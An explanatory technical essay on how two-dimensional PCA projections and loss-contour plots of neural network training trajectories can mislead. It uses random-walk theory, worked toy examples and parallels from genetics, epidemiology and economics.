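# How low-dimensional projections of neural network training can mislead

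## How a training run is drawn in two dimensions

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these numbers until the function does its task well. A small image classifier has thousands of parameters, and a large language model has billions. If each parameter gets its own axis, a trained model is a single point in a very high-dimensional parameter space, and a training run is a path through that space, called the training trajectory. Researchers often draw this path in two dimensions as a line of dots, with contour lines behind it showing the network's error.

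Researchers use two-dimensional plots of training to conclude that a run settled in a basin (a region where the error stays low), turned a corner when its learning changed, or reached the same solution as another run. A typical figure, from October 2026, appears in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. One run first imitated worked solutions, then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a checking program rewards the model's own correct answers. The other run kept a single objective throughout. Cheng and colleagues projected checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from both runs onto one shared plane, which captured 82.9% of the variance (the checkpoints' total squared spread). The two-stage path bends by about 107° at the sixth checkpoint, where the objective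 changes. Its turns add up to 369°, compared with 58° for the single-objective path, which Cheng and colleagues describe as the more direct route to a better endpoint.

Repeating the measurement in ten dimensions, which held 96.0% of the variance, changed the totals to 291° and 71°. The order of the totals stayed the same, but a fifth of the two-stage run's turning depended on the choice of plane. The large bend coincides with a known change in the training method, which is some evidence for it from outside the projection. Often there is no such event to check against. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, for instance, recommends statistical tools of this kind for finding distinct phases of training in the first place.

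Misreading the picture does little harm if the picture is only an illustration, but it does more if someone infers from a wide, smooth valley that a model will do well on new data or will still refuse dangerous requests after further training. The picture may leave out the direction along which the model fails.

### Loss, gradient steps and curvature

The error is usually called the loss. For a network with parameters θ, it is an average over m training examples, L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), where ℓ measures how far the network's output for the input xᵢ is from the desired output yᵢ. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, estimates the gradient of the loss from a small random batch of examples. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so SGD takes a short step the opposite way: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ is the estimated gradient and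 η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Because the batches differ, part of each step is noise. Trajectory plots use only the checkpoints, so they omit any steps between them.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of parameters, and it gives the curvature. Along a direction u of length one, the curvature is uᵀHu. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to one another. A point where the gradient is zero is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, because the loss then rises in every direction. It is a saddle if some eigenvalues are positive and some negative, because the loss then rises in some directions and falls in others.

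### Principal component analysis of a trajectory

The standard way to choose the plane is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. For a training run it goes like this:

1. Save n checkpoints, each a list of d numbers, and stack them as the rows of an n × d matrix.
2. Subtract from each column its own mean, so that the average checkpoint sits at the origin. Call the result X.
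3. Form the d × d covariance matrix XᵀX/n and find its eigenvectors. The one with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to PC1, and so on.
4. Project: take the inner product of each row of X with PC1 and with PC2. These two numbers are the checkpoint's coordinates in the drawing.
5. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them. This is the explained variance of that component.

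A toy run with three parameters (a, b, c) can be worked by hand. Its four checkpoints are (0, 2, −0.1), (2, 0, 0.3), (4, 0, −0.3) and (6, 2, 0.1). Subtracting their mean, (3, 1, 0), gives the columns (−3, −1, 1, 3) for a, (1, −1, −1, 1) for b and (−0.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.1) for c. Every pair of columns has inner product zero, so the principal components here are the three parameter axes. The columns' sums of squares are 20, 4 and 0.2, so PC1 explains 82.6% of the variance and PC2 16.5%. A two-dimensional plot captures 99.2% of the variance.

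In a real network, each component is usually a mixture of nearly all the weights. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, overlooked this. They trained a one-layer classifier on "unlearnable" data, which its owners have altered so that models learn little from it, and labelled the leading components of the run as "parameters". From the plots they concluded that models trained on such data take "detours" to the minimum, and supposed that only a few key parameters undergo normal learning. But PCA orders components by how much movement occurs along them, so later components show less movement in every run, on any data, and this gives no information about which weights matter.

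Step 3 looks impractical for large d. Lorch (2016), in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, saved an image classifier with 145,578 parameters 1,000 times, and the covariance matrix for that run has about 21 billion entries. The way round it is the much smaller n × n matrix XXᵀ, whose entry in row s and column t is the inner product of the centred checkpoints s and t. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of XᵀX. To see why, suppose that u has length one and XXᵀu = λu, with λ above zero. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

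XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu),

so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. (It cannot be the zero vector, because then λu would be zero as well.) The same argument with X and Xᵀ exchanged runs the other way, so neither matrix has a non-zero eigenvalue that the other lacks.

The length of Xᵀu is √λ, so the principal component is v = Xᵀu/√λ and the plotted coordinates are Xv = √λ u. Each coordinate of the drawn path, read in order of time, is therefore an eigenvector of the table of inner products between checkpoints, scaled by √λ. The drawing depends only on this table, so two runs with the same table give the same drawing, up to a mirror image, even if only one of them learned something. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) based their analysis on this identity in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. The identity can also save memory, because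 the principal components can be computed from the table instead of a d × d matrix. In *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks*, Moustafa, Kummer and colleagues (2025) left out the PCA results for one model because the computation needed more than 256 GB of memory, which they attributed to the d × d matrix. They trained for at most 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and saved the parameters once per epoch, so the table of inner products would have had at most about a million entries.

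Researchers carry out step 2 in different ways, which changes the numbers. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) subtracts the final checkpoint instead of the mean. *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes* (2026) uses the line from the initial parameters to the final ones as one axis, and PCA only for the second. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) does not centre its 51 checkpoints, arguing that centring removes the run's steady drift, and finds the trajectory "overwhelmingly one-dimensional".

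That reasoning is mistaken, because subtracting one fixed vector from every checkpoint leaves the differences between checkpoints unchanged. Centring does affect the quantity that PCA divides up, which is the spread around the mean with centring and the squared distance from the reference point without it. A run that travels far from its start will have most of that squared distance in one direction. In the toy run, measuring from the first checkpoint instead of the mean raises PC1's share from 82.6% to 91.6% for the same checkpoints.

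### The path is a projection, the contours are a slice

The dots and the contours in these figures come from different calculations, both of which use a reference point p, such as the mean or the final checkpoint, and two chosen directions, v₁ and v₂. The dots are projections of the checkpoints onto the plane. Checkpoint θₜ appears at the coordinates α = (θₜ − p)·v₁ and β = (θₜ − p)·v₂, and its displacement from p outside those two directions is discarded. The contours show a slice of the loss, f(α, β) = L(p + αv₁ + βv₂), calculated at points in the plane itself, and the run may never have visited any of them.

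The literature often blurs the difference between evaluating the loss on a plane and projecting training states onto it. *GradVis* (2019), which presents a software toolbox for such figures, describes the toolbox as "projecting" the loss landscape, although its formula evaluates the loss on a plane. *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (2026), on electrical circuits that learn, separates the two steps by first computing the loss on a grid of points in the plane and then working out where each stored state of the circuit falls.

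A checkpoint is in general p + αv₁ + βv₂ + r, where r is the part that the projection threw away. Unless r is zero, the checkpoint lies above or below the page, and its loss differs from the contour under its dot. The toy run shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the loss is

L = 0.1(a − 6)² + 0.1(b − 2)² + 20c².

The PCA plane passes through the mean (3, 1, 0), so c is zero everywhere on it.

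| Checkpoint | Position in the drawing (PC1, PC2) | Loss read off the contours | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 1) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 0.0 | 0.2 |

On the contour map, the loss falls steadily from the start, but the first step left the true loss unchanged at 3.8. The plane holds 99.2% of the variance, but the missing 0.8% is enough to hide this. To second order, the gap between the true loss and the contour is g·r + ½rᵀHr, where r is the displacement from the plane to the checkpoint, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian at the point of the plane beneath it. Here g has no component along c, and the curvature along c is 40, compared with 0.2 along a and b. The gap at checkpoint 2 is therefore ½ × 40 × 0.3² = 1.8. PCA ranks directions by how far the parameters moved along them, regardless of curvature. Shifting the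 plane to pass through the final checkpoint makes the map's loss exact there, but leaves it wrong by 1.6 at checkpoints 2 and 3.

Moustafa and colleagues give the same decomposition and warn that the true loss may differ from the plotted one. Yet they count at least three local minima near the end of a plotted run and take them as a sign that the run ended short of the optimum. These are minima of the plotted slice, and the loss could still decrease from any of them along a direction outside the plane.

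### From a straight line to a plane

The first modern plots were one-dimensional and did not show the training trajectory. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, computed the loss at points on the straight line between a network's initial and final parameters, (1 − α)θ_initial + αθ_final. They found that the loss usually fell smoothly along this line. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed this for handwritten digits but not for larger modern networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that SGD does not follow the line, so they made a second kind of figure, with progress along the line on one axis and distance from it on the other.

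They also tested the second figure on random walks, which involve no learning. They generated walks of 1,000 steps, treated step 900 as the "solution", and found that the curve approached the same simple arc as the number of dimensions grew. The curve's shape was therefore not evidence about SGD. Its height was still informative, and for one digit classifier it showed that the straight line captured at least two thirds of the length of the parameter vector throughout training.

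Another limitation Lorch saw in that figure is that deviations of equal size look identical whatever their direction. PCA, which Marcus Gallagher and Tom Downs had already used on multilayer networks in 2003, would keep more of the path's shape. In all of Lorch's successful runs, PC1 increased throughout, while PC2 rose and then fell, usually turning near the halfway point. The pattern held for two datasets and several optimizer settings. Some pairs of components traced circles or Lissajous curves, the looping figures that appear when two coordinates are cosines of different frequencies. Lorch tentatively suggested that the loops arise because gradient descent with momentum behaves like a system of damped springs near a minimum. She picked the published views by hand from the first twelve components, and wrote that what PC1 and PC2 represent was still unknown.

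Li and colleagues made the contour map popular. To show the loss around a trained network, they plotted it on a plane through the final parameters, using two rescaled random directions. Random directions captured almost none of a run's movement, so for trajectories they used two PCA directions and drew the path over the loss contours. In their image classifiers, these two directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation. Some paths seemed to "orbit" the solution while the learning rate was high and then to kink, which Li and colleagues interpreted as the run falling into the nearest local minimum. The kinks come at the epochs where they had cut the learning rate, so it is credible that the run's behaviour really changed then. The claim that it fell into a local minimum is stronger, because it concerns every direction, including those that captured the other 10% to 60% of the variation.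 Li and colleagues also urged care in judging convexity from a plot that leaves out so many dimensions.

Researchers have since used these tools well beyond image classifiers. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, applied straight lines, random planes, Hessian eigenvalues and trajectory plots to networks that solve differential equations, and concluded that the loss looks smooth and convex near the solution. Within two years of Lorch's work, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found a different explanation for the loops when they applied the same PCA to a high-dimensional random walk and it also traced Lissajous curves.

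## Why a random walk looks orderly under PCA

A random walk is a path whose steps are independent and average to zero. In two or three dimensions it looks like a scribble. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated one with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and applied PCA to it as if it were a training run. The walk's position along PC1 changed steadily from start to finish, while its position along PC2 moved one way until the halfway point and then came back. Plotted against each other, the two components formed a clean arch, and PC1 alone accounted for about 60% of the variance. The simulated curves matched a formula so closely that the difference was mostly smaller than the width of the plotted lines.

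### Independent steps are almost perpendicular

Write the walk as

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ, with x₀ = 0,

where ξₜ is the random step. The n checkpoints x₁, …, xₙ are points in d dimensions, in units that make the average squared length of a step equal to 1. Because the steps are independent, the inner product of two different steps averages zero in any number of dimensions. In few dimensions, individual pairs stray far from that average. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the typical size of the inner product is 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Two steps in 10,000 dimensions therefore usually meet within a degree of a right angle. With Gaussian noise, the squared lengths settle close to 1 in the same way.

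This fixes the inner products between checkpoints too. Checkpoints 300 and 500 have their first 300 steps in common. Each shared step contributes about 1 to their inner product, and the products of different steps contribute almost nothing. In general,

xₛ·xₜ ≈ min(s, t),

and the squared distance between two checkpoints is about |s − t|, the number of steps between them. No property of the noise is left in the table except its overall scale.

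A PCA drawing depends only on this table, so all random walks with the same number of steps give nearly the same drawing if they have enough dimensions. The tutorial *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* (2022) notes that this holds for the plotted coordinates but not for the axes, which still depend on the noise. Two independent walks can therefore produce matching pictures in unrelated planes. Similarly, a resemblance between two training runs in separate PCA plots is not evidence that they moved in the same direction.

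### Why the components are cosines

Let K be the table of inner products after centring. Its eigenvectors are easiest to find through another matrix, L, which compares each entry of a list u with its neighbours:

(Lu)ₜ = (uₜ − uₜ₋₁) + (uₜ − uₜ₊₁).

At the two ends, the bracket with the missing neighbour drops out. The matrix L is the Laplacian of the path graph, which is n points joined in a row. L has 1, 2, 2, …, 2, 1 on its diagonal and −1 next to it.

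L undoes K on lists that sum to zero, meaning that LKu = u for every such list u. Row s of the uncentred table, min(s, t), rises by one at every step until t = s and is flat from there on. Applying L, which compares each entry with its neighbours, gives 1 at t = s, −1 at the first checkpoint and zero elsewhere. (For s = 1 the two cancel.) When the rows are weighted by the entries of u and added, the contributions of −1 cancel because those entries sum to zero. Centring only adds constants, which L removes. Since both matrices also turn constant lists into zero, K is the pseudo-inverse of L. The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors, and their non-zero eigenvalues are reciprocals.

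Now try uₜ = cos(πk(t − ½)/n) for a whole number k from 1 to n − 1. The identity cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b gives

2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁ = (2 − 2cos(πk/n)) uₜ = 4 sin²(πk/2n) uₜ.

The ½ in the cosine takes care of the ends: the formula has the same value at t = 0 and t = 1, so the missing bracket would have been zero anyway. These cosines are therefore eigenvectors of L, and the eigenvalues of K are

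λₖ = 1/(4 sin²(πk/2n)), for k = 1, …, n − 1.

Their sum is the total squared spread of the walk. Before centring, the diagonal of the table adds up to 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. Centring subtracts (n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, which leaves (n² − 1)/6.

Moore and Ahmed (2017) had already given the pseudo-inverse, the eigenvalues and this sum in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, a study of how influenza evolves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) followed their approach and wrote that they had corrected several errors in it, including the sum. But Moore and Ahmed's sum is right for a centred walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's sum, n(n + 1)/2, is for an uncentred walk, as *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* later noted. With that sum as the denominator, the shares of a long walk would add up to only a third. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein still arrived at the correct shares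 because they then required them to add up to one. Moore and Ahmed did omit a factor of 3 from the share for a walk of finite length.

The second weak point of the 2018 derivation is that it replaces the matrices with circulant ones, in which the last checkpoint is a neighbour of the first. A conference reviewer of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's paper complained of an "extremely precarious level of rigor" and named this replacement as an example. The complaint has some substance. A circulant matrix describes a walk that returns to its start, and its eigenvalues come in equal pairs, so PC1 and PC2 would each explain 30% of the variance and the projected path would be a circle. The exact calculation doesn't need the replacement, and for long walks it agrees with their published formula, so their result stands.

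### Five checkpoints by hand

For n = 5, the total spread is (25 − 1)/6 = 4. The table shows where each checkpoint lands.

| Checkpoint | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.17 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.17 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.97 | 0.44 | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Eigenvalue | 2.618 | 0.724 | 0.382 | 0.276 |
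| Share of variance | 65.5% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 6.9% |

The walk consists of four steps of length 1, each perpendicular to the other three, so it moves equally far in each of four dimensions. It involves no learning, yet the first two principal components hold 83.5% of the variance. In the drawing, the PC1 coordinate falls at every step, while the PC2 coordinate falls until the third checkpoint and then rises.

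The drawing also makes the path look straighter than it is. The real path turns 90° at each of the three middle checkpoints, a total of 270°, while the drawn path turns 27°, 63° and 27°, a total of 117°.

### Long walks and Lissajous curves

When n is large, the sine in the formula is close to its argument, so λₖ ≈ n²/(π²k²). Dividing by the total, which is about n²/6, gives the share of component k:

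ρₖ = 6/(π²k²).

As the number of checkpoints in a random walk grows, PC1's share of the variance approaches 60.8% and PC2's approaches 15.2%, for a total of 76.0%, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80%. It takes 12 components to reach 95% and 66 to reach 99%. The total for the first two components is close to its limit even with few checkpoints, at 77.8% with ten and 76.4% with twenty.

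With the scaling by √λₖ, the plotted coordinate along component k of a long walk is approximately

(√(2n)/(πk)) · cos(πk(t − ½)/n).

Over the course of the walk, the projection onto PC1 traces half a cosine wave. The projection onto PC2 traces a full wave at half of PC1's height, and the projection onto PC3 traces one and a half waves at a third of PC1's height. Plotting any two of these projections against each other gives a Lissajous curve. For PC1 and PC2, the curve is a parabola, because cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, and its turning point comes exactly halfway through the walk. For PC2 and PC3, the curve is a loop that crosses itself.

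Lorch found these same shapes in image classifiers. A random walk produces them without momentum or a minimum to circle, so damped springs are not needed to explain them. The explained variance in such plots should also be read with caution, because a process with no preferred direction gives 76%, well within the range that Li and colleagues reported for their training runs. Real training runs differ from a random walk because they also have drift, but an arch with a high explained variance is not enough to distinguish the two.

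### How the roughness disappears

The smooth curve is puzzling because the walk makes a right-angle turn at every checkpoint. *The purposeful drunkard* is an essay that shows PCA plots of random walks. One reader expected PCA to stretch the path out, but could not see why the path looked smooth from one point to the next yet turned back and forth over the whole walk.

The cosine formula explains this. Along component k, the step from checkpoint t to checkpoint t + 1 has length √(2/n) · |sin(πkt/n)|. The squares of these lengths over all n − 1 steps add up to 1 for every k. Each component therefore has an equal share of the squared movement between checkpoints, and the plane of PC1 and PC2 contains 2/(n − 1) of it, which is half for five checkpoints and 0.2% for 1,000. With many checkpoints, the plot leaves out nearly all of the movement between consecutive checkpoints but keeps 76% of the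 variance in their positions.

Positions and steps differ so much because each position is the sum of all the steps before it. In any fixed direction, some long stretches of steps lean slightly one way by chance. A slight lean that lasts for hundreds of steps moves the walk a long way, while leans that keep changing sign cancel out. PCA then finds the direction in which the accumulated movement was greatest. In a long walk, this direction is only about 26° from the straight line between the first and last checkpoints.

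PC1 therefore describes where the walk went, but it does not help predict the next stretch, because the coming steps are independent of the past ones. Moore and Ahmed showed this with two walks in 100 dimensions, one with equal noise in every direction and one with steps ten times larger in 14 of the dimensions. PCA put most of the variance of both walks into the first component. They then took the components from the first half of each walk and measured the variance along them in short pieces of the second half. Measured this way, the uniform walk had about the same variance in every component, while the uneven walk had high variance in 14.

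### How many dimensions it takes

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein state their result for any noise with zero mean and a finite covariance matrix whose rank is much larger than the number of steps. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the noise acts, so a large parameter count is not enough. If a network had a billion weights but its noise stayed within two fixed directions, the run would be a two-dimensional walk, and PCA would only rotate it. The noise need not be equally strong in all directions. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein ran 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions with a randomly generated covariance matrix, they got noisier but still recognizable Lissajous curves, and each component's share of the variance agreed with the formula until the last components.

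That second simulation had only as many dimensions as steps, which suggests that the stated condition is stricter than necessary. Onatski and Wang (2024) proved this in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* for a broad class of persistent data that includes random walks. Their theorem lets the number of dimensions and the number of steps both grow, at any relative rate. It requires that the effective rank of the noise, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction, grow without limit, even if slowly. (For persistent noise, the relevant variance is the long-run one.) The leading components of a random walk then approach the same cosines, with eigenvalues proportional to 1/(πk)². Assuming far more dimensions than steps is convenient because it makes the individual steps perpendicular, but the leading components depend only on sums over long stretches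 of steps, in which chance overlaps between individual steps mostly cancel.

Adding dimensions makes a random walk look smoother under PCA but barely changes the average share of its variance in PC1. In Moore and Ahmed's simulations, that average stayed close to 61% whatever the walk's length or dimension, so a share near 60% could come from a walk in ten dimensions or ten million. Only the scatter around the average shrank as dimensions were added, and some low-dimensional walks therefore had less of their variance in PC1 than high-dimensional ones. *The purposeful drunkard* plots walks on their top two components. The walk in five dimensions looks ragged, the one in 25 begins to show an apparent direction, and the one in 500 moves steadily from left to right.

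The essay's author had been misled by this effect in research with Nina Panickssery. They were running a sampler on a network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks). The sampler explores the parameters around a trained network by adding noise to gradient steps. All their large-scale measurements indicated that it was unbiased. But a plot of its top two principal components showed a structured curve, so they concluded that it must be biased in some directions that did not affect the other measurements. The author warned other users of such samplers about the bias, but later made the same plot for a random walk and recognized the curve. The measurements had been sound, and only the plot had suggested a bias.

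### Smoothness in time is enough

PCA produces similar waves from most sequences in which nearby points resemble each other more than distant ones, whether or not the sequence is random. In effect, PCA finds a weight for each checkpoint, with the weights summing to zero and their squares summing to one, that makes the weighted sum of the checkpoints as long as possible. If neighbouring checkpoints are close together, their contributions nearly cancel when the weights flip sign from one to the next, but add up when the weights change slowly. The slowest-changing pattern that sums to zero gives the beginning and end of the run opposite signs. The next slowest that is perpendicular to it gives the middle the opposite sign to both ends. These patterns are PC1 and PC2 of the random walk. If each checkpoint were instead an independent draw around a fixed centre, all patterns would give equally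 long sums on average, and no component would stand out.

Shinn made the general argument in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which concerns recordings of brain activity and behaviour. According to Dyer and Kording's summary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth in time or space, and from brief signals shifted in time relative to one another. An experimenter may therefore infer an oscillation in the brain even though no single recording oscillates. Dyer and Kording compare PCA of smooth data to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and drops fast ones. Very different signals can have similar slow parts, so they can give similar components. They add that even jPCA, a more specialized variant that looks for rotating patterns in neural activity, can find rotations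 where none exist.

Training runs are smooth in this sense almost by construction, because each checkpoint is the previous one plus a limited change. But a smooth curve in the plot is not evidence that individual weights changed gradually, because even a run made up entirely of sudden changes can satisfy the requirement. Suppose every weight jumps exactly once, by the same amount up or down, at its own random moment. The changes between successive checkpoints then involve different weights, so they are perpendicular, and if about the same number of weights jump in each interval, they are equally long. That gives the same table of inner products as the random walk, and therefore the same smooth arch. Similarly, Onatski and Wang applied PCA to many series that have only two possible values and seldom switch between them, and found wave-like components much like those of other persistent data.

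Researchers in other fields, including population genetics, had met the same waves earlier. Genetic data vary smoothly across space because populations that live close together tend to be genetically similar, even without a particular migration. This pattern is known as isolation by distance. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues pioneered maps of the principal components of human genetic variation, and interpreted the gradients and waves in them as traces of particular migrations. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) describe how isolation by distance also creates periodic shapes in such maps, which makes the signs of specific migrations hard to identify. A wave on the map can therefore appear with or without a migration.

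Moore and Ahmed's influenza study is closer to a training run, because a virus lineage also moves by accumulating changes. Laboratories measure how well antibodies against one strain block another, and researchers turn these measurements into distances on an "antigenic map". Two-dimensional maps of H3N2 had predicted held-out distances with a correlation of about 80% between predicted and measured values, and extra dimensions did not help. Moore and Ahmed showed that this need not mean the virus evolves in a space of few dimensions. They generated artificial data from a random walk in 100 dimensions, fitted maps of two to 20 dimensions to 90% of the distances, and predicted the remaining 10%. Maps with more than two dimensions again predicted no better than two-dimensional ones.

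Predicting held-out data usually guards against reading too much into a fit, but it failed here because the held-out distances came from the same stretch of the same walk, and an arch fitted to part of that walk also fits the rest. The test that worked used the second half of a walk, whose steps had played no part in choosing the components. Moore and Ahmed then compared the real data with simulated walks. The squared distance between strains grew roughly in proportion to the years between them, as it does in a high-dimensional walk, and they judged a walk of fewer than ten dimensions unlikely. A later version of the study, by Moore, Ahmed and Antia, describes the measurements as consistent with a walk in very high dimensions.

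Economists encountered the problem when using PCA to look for a few common factors driving many long series, such as prices, output and employment. In 2009 Harald Uhlig examined an analysis of 245 quarterly series by generating artificial series that were equally persistent but independent of one another, so they had no common factors. The leading components explained nearly the same share of the variance in both sets. According to *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021), the match was so close that he first suspected a coding error. The paper gives the theory for series that behave like random walks. It shows that the usual aids for deciding how many components are real, such as a plot of the eigenvalues in descending order and the standard statistical criteria, also point to a few factors when there are none. It recommends repeating the analysis on the changes from one period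 to the next and comparing the results. For a pure random walk, the leading components then disappear because the steps have no direction in common.

Differencing also removes slow movements that are real. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) propose a compromise in which they forecast each series from its own past and apply PCA to the forecast errors. The errors of two-year-ahead forecasts retain the business cycle, but they overlap from month to month and so are smooth in time, which again creates some risk of spurious factors. In their simulations, two-year forecasts worked well with 50 years of data. For shorter records, they recommend forecasting only a year or a month ahead.

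## How drift, curvature, averaging and checkpoint spacing shape the picture

Unlike a pure random walk, training has a gradient that pushes the weights in a consistent direction, curvature that pulls them towards a minimum, and steps that usually shrink as the learning rate falls. The researcher also chooses which checkpoints to save and whether to average them before applying PCA. All of these factors affect the inner products between checkpoints, and therefore the PCA plot.

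### A weak drift can dominate the variance

Suppose that each step is the sum of a fixed part of length μ, always in the same direction m, and a random part of typical length σ:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + μm + σξₜ.

After n steps the drift has carried the path a distance nμ. The noise has carried it only about √n σ. The same difference appears in the spread around the mean. The drift spaces the checkpoints evenly along a line, which gives a squared spread of n(n² − 1)μ²/12, and the random part contributes (n² − 1)σ²/6. The drift's share of the total variance is therefore

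D = nμ²/(nμ² + 2σ²).

With 1,000 steps and a drift one tenth the size of the noise, D is 10/12, or 83%. PC1's share is higher because it also picks up some of the noise. Weights that rise evenly from the first checkpoint to the last capture all of the drift's spread and, in a long run, 60% of the random part's. PCA finds the weights that capture the most spread, so PC1's share is at least D + 0.6(1 − D), which is 93% here. The table gives results for other drift strengths, also with 1,000 steps.

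| Drift per step | Drift's share of variance | PC1's share of variance | Noise's share of each step's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 61% | 100% |
| 0.03σ | 31% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.1σ | 83% | 93% | 99.0% |
| 0.3σ | 98% | 99% | 91.7% |

A PC1 share of 93% is good evidence of a drift, since a pure high-dimensional walk gives 61%. But we can infer little from it about most of the updates, because noise still makes up 99% of each step's squared length. In this example, the accumulated noise also tilts PC1 about 19° away from the direction of the drift.

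Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long run with constant drift, PC1 picks out the drift and the remaining components behave like a walk without drift. More exactly, they behave like that walk's second and later components. PC1 already captures the steady rise through the run, so PC2 traces a full cosine wave, as in a walk without drift, and the arch remains even when the drift is strong. The path moves along PC1 at a steady speed instead of slowing down near the ends, so the two ends of the arch flare outwards.

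A training run can have a high PC1 share and still perform poorly. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* compares optimizers on a language model with 51 million parameters. Between steps 600 and 2,000, PC1 held 100.0% of the squared displacement under SGD with momentum, but 61.5% under AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately. By step 4,000, the SGD run had a much higher loss on held-out text, 5.1 compared with 1.6 for the AdamW run.

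### A noisy run stays away from the minimum

Near a minimum, the gradient pulls the weights back. The simplest model of this is the discrete Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk in a bowl whose lowest point is at the origin:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

The random step again has a typical length of 1. For gradient descent in a bowl of curvature h, the pull has strength α = ηh, where η is the learning rate.

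In high dimensions a random step is almost perpendicular to the line back to the minimum. By Pythagoras, such a step takes a path at distance r out to √(r² + 1), which adds about 1/(2r). The pull removes αr. For small α, the two effects balance when r is about 1/√(2α). The exact condition is r² = (1 − α)²r² + 1, which gives

r = 1/√(α(2 − α)).

If α = 0.01, the path settles on a shell about 7.1 step lengths from the minimum. A path that starts at the minimum moves out to the shell, and one that starts far outside approaches it exponentially. Each coordinate keeps crossing zero, but with thousands of coordinates, they almost never all come close to zero at once. In 10,000 dimensions, the distance from the minimum typically varies by less than 1%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 3,000 steps in 30,000 dimensions for several values of α, and the distances matched the formula well.

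In a two-dimensional drawing, the path may appear to pass right over the minimum when it is really seven step lengths away.

The average of many positions approaches the minimum, but slowly. With α = 0.01, the average of 1,000 consecutive positions is about 3.0 step lengths from the minimum, and the average of 10,000 is 1.0 away. The path takes roughly 1/α steps to move to an unrelated part of the shell, and averaging helps only when it covers many times that number of steps.

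The pull also flattens the PCA spectrum. The eigenvalues are approximately

λₖ = 1/[α² + 2(1 − α)(1 − cos(πk/n))].

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein print this formula with 2πk/n in the cosine, but they use πk/n for the plain walk. Only πk/n recovers the plain walk's eigenvalues when α is zero. For components with k well below nα/π, the α² term dominates, so the leading eigenvalues are nearly equal. With 1,000 steps and α = 0.01, PC1's share of the variance drops from 61% to roughly 20%. If α is much smaller than 1/n, the run ends before the pull has had much effect, and the projection looks like that of a random walk.

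### Flat directions usually dominate, but not always

In a real loss, curvature differs between directions. The path soon stops spreading in steep directions but keeps wandering in flat ones. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps has equal noise in 10,000 directions, with a pull of α = 0.1 in 9,900 of them and none in the other 100. The flat directions receive 1% of the noise, but even without drift they account for about 24% of the variance and 91% of PC1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein conclude that the flattest directions dominate the projection after enough steps, even if there are relatively few of them.

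It requires noise of similar strength in flat and steep directions, but SGD noise is usually stronger where the curvature is higher. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the stronger noise in steep directions offsets the stronger pull toward the minimum, and in the long run the weights vary equally in all directions.

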